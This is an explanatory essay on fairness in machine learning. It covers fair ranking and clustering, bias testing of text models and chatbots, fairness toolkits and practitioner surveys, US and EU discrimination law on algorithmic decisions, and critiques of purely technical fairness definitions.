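Moving one item up in a ranking always moves another down, whereas a classifier can approve one applicant without refusing another unless places are limited. The ranked items often belong to people or businesses that depend on being seen, so these suppliers, as well as users, can have a claim to fair treatment.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Recommendation*, give examples of unfairness to users and to sellers. A job site may recommend low-paid jobs more often to one group of users. An online shop may give popular sellers far more exposure than less popular sellers with equally good products. The researchers write that research on fair ranking usually considers only the items, while research on recommendation has to consider users as well.

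Some of the measures that Caton and Haas collected add up the attention each item receives over time, because no single ranking can give two similar items equal attention. Suppose a comparison site scores two lenders' offers at 0.81 and 0.80, and 70% of users choose whichever offer comes first. If the site always ranks by score, a difference of 0.01 gives the first lender 70% of the customers. Alternating the order gives each lender half.

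Fairness to suppliers can conflict with fairness to users. Suppose the site promises a small lender 100 of its next 1,000 customers, and the small lender charges slightly more than its competitor. Of the 1,000 customers, half are in group A and half are in group B. If the site sends the small lender only customers from B, 20% of B and nobody in A will get the more expensive loan. If it splits the 100 evenly, 10% of each group will get it. That treats the two groups alike, but 100 customers still pay more so that the small lender can compete. Comparing user groups can't settle whether they should, because that is a question about the market.

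Recommendations also affect the data that later models learn from. A site that always puts the same lender first will record more clicks for it, and a model trained on those clicks may score that lender even higher. Li and colleagues describe this feedback loop and add that recommendation data are often extremely sparse, because each user has responded to only a few items.

### Clustering and text

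Clustering sorts similar cases together without a recorded right answer, so true positive rates and calibration have no meaning. Most fair clustering methods instead try to balance the groups within each cluster. Suppose the lender wants to divide its 2,000 applicants into four clusters and send each cluster a different offer. Caton and Haas describe a method that first forms small balanced sets called "fairlets", for example by pairing each applicant from A with a similar one from B. A standard algorithm then clusters the pairs without splitting any, so every cluster is half A and half B.

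Balance can make the clusters less useful. Group A has 500 good risks and B has 200, so at least 300 good risks in A must be paired with poor risks in B. An offer that suits one person in such a pair may not suit the other. Fair clustering also takes much more computing than ordinary clustering, although researchers have found faster approximations.

In text, information about a person's group can appear in names, pronouns or dialect, so developers can't remove it by deleting a column from a table. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, give the example of Google Translate, which translated "She is an engineer, he is a nurse" into Turkish and back into English as "He is an engineer, she is a nurse". Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so the Turkish sentence didn't indicate gender, and the software chose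 English pronouns that matched the stereotypes.

A translation can be wrong without being a decision to approve or refuse anyone. A common way to test text software is to change the group a text mentions and compare the results. Sentiment analysis software rates how positive a text is, and Caton and Haas cite studies where it rated a text as more negative when only the race or gender mentioned was changed. Most of the remedies they found change the training text, for instance by replacing particular words or balancing the examples.

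### Large language models

A large language model that gives a yes-or-no answer about a person acts as a classifier, so all the rates in the lender's table apply to it. The experiments in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* used language models this way.

Many other uses don't fit the table. Suppose the lender adds a chatbot to its website, and people ask it whether to apply for a loan or how to improve their credit record. Its replies are several paragraphs long and neither approve nor refuse a loan, and usually nothing that happens later shows whether they were right. Selection rates and true positive rates are undefined until someone sorts the replies into categories.

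Developers can still compare a chatbot's replies for different groups. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed a chatbot developer who had submitted the same query using Christian and Muslim test cases. The developer considered the chatbot fair if the results were equal.

The lender could send its chatbot 200 questions signed with names common in A and another 200 signed with names common in B, then have someone mark each reply as encouraging or discouraging. If 60% of the replies to A and 50% of the replies to B are encouraging, the gap is 10 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9.7, which is barely enough to suggest a real difference. The result also depends on how the reviewer defines "encouraging", and the test misses other differences, such as the chatbot mentioning cheaper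 loans only to people in A.

A language model also has many uses, such as answering customers, summarizing their files and writing refusal letters, and equal treatment in one task doesn't guarantee it in another. A bank can list the decisions its credit classifier makes, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use in advance, so those who use it for a particular task have to do some of the testing.

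The methods for reducing unfairness carry over only partly to language models. A developer who trains a language model can change its training text or add a penalty during training. A lender that rents the finished model usually can't do either, and it can adjust thresholds only if the model produces a usable score. It can still change the instructions and examples it gives the model, or have staff review the replies. Mim and colleagues found that specialized models for language and images were among the areas with the least ready-made support.

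### The skills gap

Caton and Haas's fourth dilemma is that modelling tools are much easier to use than fairness methods. They give the examples of software such as RapidMiner and Google's Cloud AutoML, which can train a model with little or no programming, and online marketplaces that sell finished models. Someone can use these products, or a platform like the Ontario college's, without knowing what a false positive rate is.

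Caton and Haas also warn that researchers had paid little attention to systems in which one model's output feeds another. Suppose a lender uses one model to screen applicants and a second to choose among those who pass. At each stage, group B's selection rate is 85% of group A's, which is above the 80% threshold American regulators use. Over both stages, group B's rate is only about 72% of group A's, but two teams that each checked only their own model would miss this.

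Free toolkits are the main attempt to close the skills gap. AI Fairness 360, usually called AIF360, comes from IBM and includes about 70 fairness measures. Fairlearn is a community project with fewer methods. This table shows which of the methods described earlier each toolkit offers, based on inventories by Das and colleagues and Defrance and colleagues:

| Method | AIF360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
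| Reweighing | Yes | No |
| Repairing features by matching quantiles | Yes | No |
| Learned fair representations | Yes | No |
| Reductions approach | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes |
| Reject option | Yes | No |
| Adjusting outputs for equalized odds | Yes | Yes |
| Combining calibration with one constraint on errors | Yes | No |

A toolkit saves programming, but the user still has to make the difficult choices. In AIF360, the user must specify which group is privileged and which outcome is favourable, and the toolkit calculates the measures whether or not those choices make sense. For example, Das and colleagues describe a project that used it to look for ethnic bias in data on police use of force. The recorded outcome was possession of a weapon, and the developer marked the value 1 as favourable.

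Of the 62 tools that Mim and colleagues found, only 32%, or about 20, had received any code changes in the past year. The others may still work, but there may be nobody fixing their errors or keeping them compatible with newer software. Thirty of the 62 detect bias but offer no way to reduce it.

### Who uses the toolkits

Das and colleagues studied how people use fairness software by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that use any of 13 fairness libraries. They found 1,885 candidates in March 2025 and kept 204 after removing false matches and projects that loaded a library but never used it. About 71% of the 204 were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials and demonstrations. The other 60 dealt with practical problems, including credit approval, hospital stays and restaurant inspections.

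The reported share of practical projects may be too low, because the researchers left out practical projects with only one contributor but don't describe a similar rule for tutorials. Their search also couldn't cover the private code of banks and other companies. On the other hand, projects that use a fairness library don't always check for fairness, and one used a library only to convert data into another format.

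Of the 60 practical projects, 50 relied on general-purpose functions, such as counts of false positives, and 10 used a ready-made measure of group fairness. None used a measure of individual fairness or one designed for subgroups. A programmer can build a group measure from simple counts, so the 50 projects may still have measured group fairness. But the results suggest that most of the 70 measures in AIF360 get little use.

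In-processing was the most common way to reduce bias in these projects, followed by pre-processing. The study's figures are inconsistent, because its percentages correspond to 29 uses of a method but its detailed table adds up to 49. Post-processing accounts for 17% of the first total and 16% of the second, close to its share of the publications in the survey by Hort and colleagues. If Cruz and Hardt are right about threshold adjustment, many of these projects could have tried a simpler method first.

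Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 posts in which users and developers of the libraries reported problems or asked questions. A third were about using datasets, and a fifth were requests for opinions, for example on how to design a feature. Some users wanted to know what fairness meant in their situation or how two measures differed. Clearer guidance might help with those questions in a way that better code won't.

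### What practitioners say

Interviews reach people who don't use the toolkits at all. Boufaied and colleagues spoke to 26 practitioners whose projects covered 23 countries. The invitations mentioned experience with AI but not fairness, so as not to attract only people who already cared about the subject. When asked to define fairness, 12 of the 26 talked about the quality or balance of the data, 10 about the behaviour of the model, and four about ethics and responsible practice. (Some gave more than one definition.)

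Several participants confused fairness with accuracy. One said that a model for Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. By that standard, the lender's classifier would pass with an accuracy of 86%, and so would a model that was right about everyone in group A but only 65% of group B. Another participant had never heard of fairness in machine learning. The interviewers explained the idea to people who didn't know it, which may account for some of the better answers later in the interviews.

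Other interviewees had more developed practices. A data science manager put fairness on the agenda of planning meetings and recorded results by gender, age and region. A machine learning engineer removed city and gender from a model and reported that it became fairer, though removing attributes often fails when proxies for them remain. But the last 14 people interviewed all said they used no formal techniques or protocols to promote fairness, and some had only looked at the data.

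The study's participants were 26 volunteers, nearly all with ten years' experience or less, so it can't show how common these habits are. Their accounts do agree with earlier research, cited in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025), showing that most companies rely on informal practices such as checklists and team discussions. The same three researchers wrote both studies, so the two aren't fully independent.

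### Documenting the methods

Some of the confusion comes from the toolkits' documentation. Defrance and colleagues looked for eight kinds of information in the documentation of the 20 methods they studied. For 13 of the methods, they couldn't find a clear statement of whether the method can handle a protected attribute with more than two values, or several attributes at once. A lender whose data includes four racial groups would have to experiment or read the code to find out whether such a method would work.

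Reweighing had some of the largest documentation gaps. The AIF360 documentation didn't explain the method's general approach, which kinds of protected attributes it accepts, what fairness definition it aims for, or whether it guarantees any level of fairness. Yet the studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed mentioned reweighing more often than any other approach. Someone who applied it hoping for equal selection rates might not learn from the documentation that equal base rates in the training data don't guarantee them.

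Defrance and colleagues propose a standard information sheet for each method, called a BiMi Sheet (short for "bias mitigation"). It has sections for:

- basic details such as the version and licence
- what the method does
- where it intervenes and which models it works with
- which definition of fairness it uses and whether it guarantees a result
- what software and data format it requires
- which datasets people have tested it on

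A BiMi Sheet describes a method for making a model fairer. Similar documents already exist for datasets and trained models. Datasheets describe how a dataset was collected and what it is suitable for, and model cards report how a model performs under different conditions. The researchers have published 24 BiMi Sheets on a searchable website, where a lender, for example, could look for methods that work with tabular data and aim for equal opportunity.

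A lender can use the sheets to avoid choosing a method that doesn't fit its model or its protected attributes, but not to decide whether to aim for equal opportunity. The 24 sheets cover only a small part of the hundreds of published methods, and their value will depend on whether developers update them when the software changes.

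## Checking an intervention against discrimination law

A method that narrows a gap between groups can be illegal if it treats people differently according to their group. Leaving the gap in place can also be illegal. In US law, the first risk falls under disparate treatment and the second under disparate impact. Since April 2025, federal agencies have been trying to eliminate disparate-impact liability.

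### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means deciding because of a protected attribute, such as by rejecting women because they are women or using software that deducts points for being a woman. Disparate impact concerns neutral rules. For example, an employer gives everyone the same test, the test excludes one group more than another, and the employer can't justify using it. In May 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, explained how disparate impact applies to hiring software in *Assessing Adverse Impact in Software, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*, which it later deleted.

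The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a Supreme Court case of 1971. The company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more black applicants, and neither had much to do with performance in the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A case now has three steps, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) explains in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*:

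1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

A discrimination claim needs more than unequal numbers to pass the first step. In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected a claim based only on the high share of nonwhite workers in a salmon company's cannery jobs, because the workers had to identify the practice that caused the disparity. With a classifier, that practice could be the model, the cut-off, or something a recruiter does afterwards.

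Fairness research is probably most useful in the third step, because a curve of accuracy against the gap between groups shows which alternatives exist. If two models are equally accurate and one has a much smaller gap, an employer will struggle to explain preferring the other. The lender's alternative from the penalty example wouldn't qualify, because it narrows the gap only by making 120 more mistakes.

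### What the 80% rule decides

The 80% rule applies to the first step but doesn't settle it. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). An employer can still justify a test that falls below this threshold, or lose a case over one that meets it.

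Suppose an employer hires 4 of 10 applicants from group A and 3 of 10 from group B. The ratio of the hiring rates is 0.75, but one more hire from B would make the rates equal. Another employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 applicants from A and 4,100 of 10,000 from B. The ratio is 0.82, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 900 people. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can count when they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count when the numbers are small.

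The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If 96% of A and 90% of B pass a screening test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.94, but people in B fail two and a half times as often. So a disparate impact ratio above 0.8 doesn't show that a classifier is lawful. For a lender, the 0.8 threshold is only a rough benchmark, because the guidelines cover employment.

### Group membership in training and in decisions

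Caton and Haas mention that changing the data or the outputs "may have legal implications" but say little about them. Whether a method counts as disparate treatment depends largely on where it uses the protected attribute.

| Method | Uses groups to build or adjust the model | Needs each new applicant's group |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the protected attribute | No | No |
| Reweighing or relabelling | Yes | No, unless the group is an input |
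| Penalties, the reductions approach, adversarial training | Yes | No, unless the group is an input |
| Repairing features by matching quantiles | Yes | Yes |
| A separate model for each group | Yes | Yes |
| Calibrating scores within each group | Yes | Yes |
| The reject option or group-specific thresholds | Yes | Yes |

When a method uses group membership only in training, two applicants with identical records get the same score whatever their group. A rejected applicant therefore cannot claim that the employer looked up their race and refused them because of it, but can still object to the purpose of the training.

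The main precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, white candidates did better, and the city threw out the results. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence that it would be liable if it kept them. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A developer who reweighs old records before anybody applies can argue that this is test design. An employer that changes its model after seeing which current applicants it would reject is much closer to New Haven's position.

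The Office of Legal Counsel argues more strictly that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination against the people who lose by it if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. By that reasoning, reweighing to raise B's selection rate is suspect even if the finished model never receives anyone's race. It's unclear how courts would apply either argument to a training method. The safest reason for an intervention is probably a documented error. If the lender recorded defaults more harshly in B than in A, it can correct the labels because they are wrong, without mentioning a target ratio.

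### Group-specific thresholds

Suppose a lender requires a score of 0.6 from applicants in group A and 0.4 from applicants in group B. Someone in group A who scores 0.5 can complain that they would have got the loan if they had belonged to group B, and they can show this without statistics.

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, which ended race-norming, forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or use different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A classifier that scores and ranks applicants looks very much like a test, though an employer might argue that it isn't one. The ban doesn't cover loans, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating against credit applicants on grounds including race and sex.

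The best argument for separate thresholds is that the same score may indicate different risks in the two groups. If people in B who score 0.4 repay as often as people in A who score 0.6, a single cut-off of 0.5 refuses people in B who are as good a risk as people it approves in A. Separate cut-offs would then apply the same standard of risk to everybody. This argument supports only thresholds that equalize risk. It doesn't justify approving people in B with a 5% chance of repaying to equalize selection rates.

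Another defence relies on two Supreme Court decisions, *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), which allow voluntary plans that take race or sex into account under narrow conditions. According to ASE's *What's New at the EEOC*, the employer has to point to a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated type of job, and the plan must be temporary and must not unnecessarily harm other employees' interests. The EEOC voted in June 2026 to rescind its guidance on such plans. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that the vote doesn't reverse the Court's decisions, though the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later cases have undermined them.

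An American employer would therefore take a large legal risk if it set different thresholds by race or sex. Yet in Cruz and Hardt's tests, adjusting thresholds for each group matched or beat every other method.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order requires all agencies to give enforcement of this liability a low priority and to review pending cases that rely on it, according to the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money.

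In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted a rule, effective 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) doesn't recognize disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The bureau argues that ECOA, unlike the Fair Housing Act, contains no wording that permits a test based on effects. Opponents answer that the old regulation, from 1977, cited ECOA's legislative history as evidence that Congress intended such a test. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

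The effect of the CFPB's rule depends on the kind of loan. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists credit cards, car finance and unsecured personal loans among the areas where the rule matters most. Many mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and the rule doesn't alter state laws.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 gives the fullest argument for the retreat. The Office argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability for unequal results have a reason to hire by race, which the government can't constitutionally push them to do. It concludes that disparate impact is legitimate only as a way of exposing practices that probably hide intentional discrimination, and it narrows each step of a case accordingly. The person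 suing must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. The employer has to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Any alternative must work just as well, costs included, and the employer wins if it is reasonably debatable whether the alternative does.

A hiring classifier would easily pass this version of the test. The 1978 guidelines require an employer whose employment test has an adverse impact to document a validation study with between 19 and 34 "essential" items, depending on the type of study, but on the Office's reading, a plausible connection to the job is enough. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues for a stricter standard in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She writes that automated screens can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain,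 so she wants the legal test to remain whether the screens measure what the job requires.

The Office's concern about quotas has some basis, since New Haven did discard its results because of race. But its reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the company lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that the finding was controversial and that there was at least a serious risk of intent. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act in a similar way, so the Court may eventually agree with the Office. For now, the Office's opinion doesn't have the force of law. *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) advises that employers can still be liable for disparate impact.

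Other agencies have followed. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in the summer of 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report workforce demographics, which would leave less data for comparing groups. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the EEOC had submitted for White House review a plan to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. The government's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. The National Law Review notes that the withdrawal would not bind other agencies that apply the guidelines. If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, it will no longer have its 80% rule, but the three steps will remain in the statute.

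### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on hiring algorithms is a private lawsuit, so the agencies can't end it by changing their priorities. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, in a federal court in California in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday's customers make the hiring decisions. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court still accepted that Workday could count as their "agent", because they had plausibly given it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

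In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join in an age claim. According to HR Dive, Workday had argued that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. In March 2026 the judge nevertheless let disparate-impact claims go forward, according to Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026).

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday says that two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure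 them. The dispute is partly about what counts as a "particular practice". When the court let the group form, it treated the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people as one policy. If every customer's settings are a separate practice, applicants may have to sue one at a time, and few could afford the statistical analysis.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a hearing is due on 9 March 2027. The court hasn't yet decided whether the tools discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion has little bearing on the age claim because it expressly leaves age discrimination aside. States are also moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

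### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law separates direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Direct discrimination is usually unlawful whatever the reason, with specific exceptions that are wider for age. The EU rules on race and sex cover both jobs and access to services such as credit, while those on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation mainly cover employment.

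Accurate statistics don't excuse direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. Group-specific thresholds face a similar problem. EU law permits some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but in 2000 the Court rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex over better-qualified candidates of the other sex.

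Using a proxy for a protected characteristic can be direct or indirect discrimination. In a case the Court decided in 2015, a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court said that this was direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons connected with ethnic origin, and that it could otherwise be indirect. A court could similarly ask why a lender gives lower scores to applicants from a particular postcode, and a table of approvals doesn't show the lender's reasons.

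*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that tests like these can't be turned into a fixed rule for software. European courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be and what evidence is enough. The courts have described the required disparity in loose and varying terms, and have set no general equivalent of the 80% rule. Wachter and her co-authors think this flexibility is mostly intended, because it lets judges take account of local circumstances. They also see a weakness in it, because people often recognize discrimination by intuition, and an applicant can't see how an algorithm treated other applicants.

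They propose giving courts a standard statistic and leaving the verdict to the judge. The statistic, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people approved, among applicants who match on chosen factors. Group B makes up 62% of the people the lender refuses and 29% of those it approves. Like conditional statistical parity, conditional demographic disparity misses a gap that arises entirely through a factor chosen for matching, such as income, so a judge would still have to decide whether that factor is fair. This division of labour seems right, although it gives a developer little certainty before a case reaches court.

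### Sensitive data for detecting bias

Checking for discrimination requires data that European privacy law restricts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age aren't special categories, so a lender can compare men and women more easily than ethnic groups.

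Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally created an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or put them on the market under their own name. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the exception now also covers deployers, the organizations that use the systems, and that it extends beyond high-risk systems to other AI systems and models. A bank that buys a credit model can therefore use the exception, as can the company that built it.

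The conditions are strict. For a provider of a high-risk system:

- the processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias
- other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be unable to do the job
- technical limits must restrict re-use of the data, with state-of-the-art security
- the provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias

In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked for the wider exception to keep the strict necessity test, the National Law Review reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amended law applies that standard.

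Article 4a allows an organization to use sensitive data it has, but it doesn't oblige applicants to disclose their ethnicity or make every correction lawful under discrimination law. It appears to fit methods such as reweighing best, because they need group membership only while someone builds and tests the model. A lender with separate thresholds for ethnic groups would have to ask every new applicant for their ethnicity for as long as it used the model, which is difficult to reconcile with a duty to delete the data once the bias is corrected.

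## Whether technical definitions leave out the social context

A lender can choose a sensible measure, satisfy it with a lawful method and still treat group B unfairly, because the classifier is only one part of how the lender makes loans. Loan officers may override its decisions, managers set the terms, and rejected applicants may have nowhere else to borrow. Critics argue that fairness research mostly leaves out this context.

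### From a fair model to a fair institution

The best-known version of this objection comes from Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Two of its five authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped to develop the repair of features by matching quantiles, and the group calls most individual papers in the field "excellent on their own terms". Their complaint is about abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. The argument has three premises:

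1. Fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, not of the tools they use.
2. Fairness researchers usually evaluate only a model, its inputs and its outputs.
3. The things they leave out can change who gets fair treatment.

If all three are true, a guarantee about the model isn't a guarantee about the institution.

Suppose the lender's officers review every approval the classifier recommends. They accept all of them in group A, but in group B they overturn a quarter of the correct ones, refusing loans to 40 people who would have repaid.

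| People who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 200 |
| The classifier approves | 400 | 160 |
| The officers then approve | 400 | 120 |
| Classifier's true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Lender's true positive rate | 80% | 60% |

An auditor who tested only the classifier would report that it satisfies equal opportunity. To solve the problem, the lender has to change what its officers do. Even if the classifier recognized all 200 repayers in B, the officers would still turn away a quarter of them, and B's rate would be 75%.

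Conversely, a lender can satisfy equal opportunity even if its classifier doesn't. This would happen if the classifier approved only 120 of B's repayers and the officers approved another 40.

### Whether any formula can define fairness

Selbst and colleagues also make a stronger claim, independent of the argument about institutions. They say that no mathematical definition can fully capture fairness, because fairness is at times procedural, contextual and politically contestable, and these properties are part of the concept.

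Fairness is procedural when it depends on how someone reached a decision. An employer who fires a worker because of her sex breaks the law, but might legally have fired the same worker for another reason. Two lenders could likewise have identical tables of approvals even though only one looked up each applicant's group. The researchers criticize earlier work on this point by two of their own members, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, who helped turn the 80% rule into a formula called disparate impact. In law, that ratio only begins a case.

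Context determines which mistakes matter. If software wrongly passes a job applicant, the employer holds an unnecessary interview, but if it wrongly rejects one, the applicant loses the chance of a job. In court, software that wrongly rates a defendant as high-risk can keep that person in jail.

Fairness is contestable because people disagree about it and laws change, but software keeps whatever definition its developers chose, which the group summarizes as "code calcifies". For example, a company that built the 80% rule into its hiring software in 2024 chose a standard that federal agencies began trying to abandon a year later.

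Fairness seems to require more than the right measure applied to the lender's final decisions, since otherwise the two lenders with identical tables would be equally fair. Someone could deny this and still accept the argument about institutions. Measures remain useful, though. If the officers' decisions open a 20-point gap between A's repayers and B's, the lender has a reason to ask the officers why, whichever theory of fairness is correct. Selbst and colleagues don't reject mathematics altogether, but they want researchers to ask whose problem each definition solves and whether the people the software affects had any say in choosing it.

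### Five traps in a pretrial court

The paper describes five mistakes, which it calls traps, and illustrates them with software that helps judges decide what happens to defendants before trial. In many American courts, a program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. A judge sees the score and then releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention.

The framing trap is a failure to consider the whole system that has to be fair. A developer might promise that if a court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, the racial disparity in treatment won't exceed a set percentage. The promise holds only if judges follow the scores. Some judges defer to them, others ignore them, and some may depart from them more often for one race than for another. In that last case the promise may be worthless, because the judge's decision, not the score,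 determines how a defendant is treated.

People fall into the portability trap when they reuse a tool where its assumptions no longer hold. Programmers admire code that works anywhere, and the same algorithm can be used to predict who will default, perform badly at work or reoffend. Selbst and colleagues call the reductions approach "a stand-out example of abstract and portable design", because it can add a fairness constraint to any classifier. But a hiring tool may rest on assumptions that are wrong in court, and two courts may have different concerns. Selbst and colleagues compare this to light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for West Africa. The equipment failed partly because the engineers hadn't considered how villages might share a generator or how people paid for electricity.

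In the formalism trap, developers treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness. A defendant may reasonably call a process unfair because nobody could challenge the score, and equal error rates don't address that complaint. A court could respond by using a model people can interpret and giving defence lawyers a formal chance to dispute its results.

The ripple effect trap is overlooking how people change when a tool is introduced. Judges might trust a score because it looks rigorous, or resent a private company's influence over their work, and their reactions may change once they have seen hundreds of scores. Defendants might adapt too. The COMPAS questionnaire included questions such as how many of a person's friends had been arrested, which gives people a reason to lie. The purpose of a decision can also shift. Lawyers recognize at least seven reasons for punishment, including rehabilitation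 and deterrence, but a risk score at sentencing measures only dangerousness, so judges may start to give that more weight. A newly elected government could also use a tool to jail people when it was meant to release more of them.

Solutionism is the assumption that the best answer to a problem involves technology. A state that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release those charged with nonviolent crimes by default, and then it wouldn't need risk scores for them. A team that starts with a model and gradually accounts for more of its social context may never compare the model with that option.

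These five traps soon became a common reference. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains them to newcomers, and *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies them to other fields, including AI safety. Cooper and Abrams see the framing trap and solutionism in research on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They say this research gains undeserved authority by presenting a social dispute as a problem that mathematics can solve.

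### Objections to the argument

Any evaluation has to leave something out. An auditor who includes the loan officers could also include the managers who set their targets, then the rival lenders, then the local job market. Selbst and colleagues accept this, and say that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They ask only that researchers include at least one social element, such as an organization or a person who might act on the output, and state where the boundary is. People can then ask whether a particular omission could change the result, instead of objecting to abstraction in general. For example, leaving out loan officers who can overturn decisions clearly could change it.

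A second reply is that a mathematical model can include the human decision-maker:

lender's true positive rate = (classifier's rate × share of its correct approvals that officers keep) + (share of repayers it refuses × share of those whom officers approve)

For group B this is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. The lender only needs to record each recommendation alongside the final decision, although it still can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem). This approach largely addresses the framing trap, but it is less convincing against ripple effects, because the figure of 0.75 describes past behaviour. If the lender lowered B's threshold to compensate, the officers might respond to the riskier recommendations by overturning a third of the correct ones instead of a quarter. B's rate could then never exceed 67%, however low the threshold.

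Defenders of classifiers can also point out that the alternative is usually a person deciding alone. Suppose the officers would approve 70% of repayers in A and 45% in B without the classifier. With it they approve 80% and 60%, so repayers in both groups do better and the gap narrows from 25 points to 20. Abandoning the classifier because it can't guarantee fairness would leave repayers in B worse off. The critics mostly agree. They describe the judgements that courts make without scores as "inherently riddled with potential for bias", and they want researchers to compare any tool with the existing human process. They also want it compared with other alternatives, such as a policy that removes the need for the decision.

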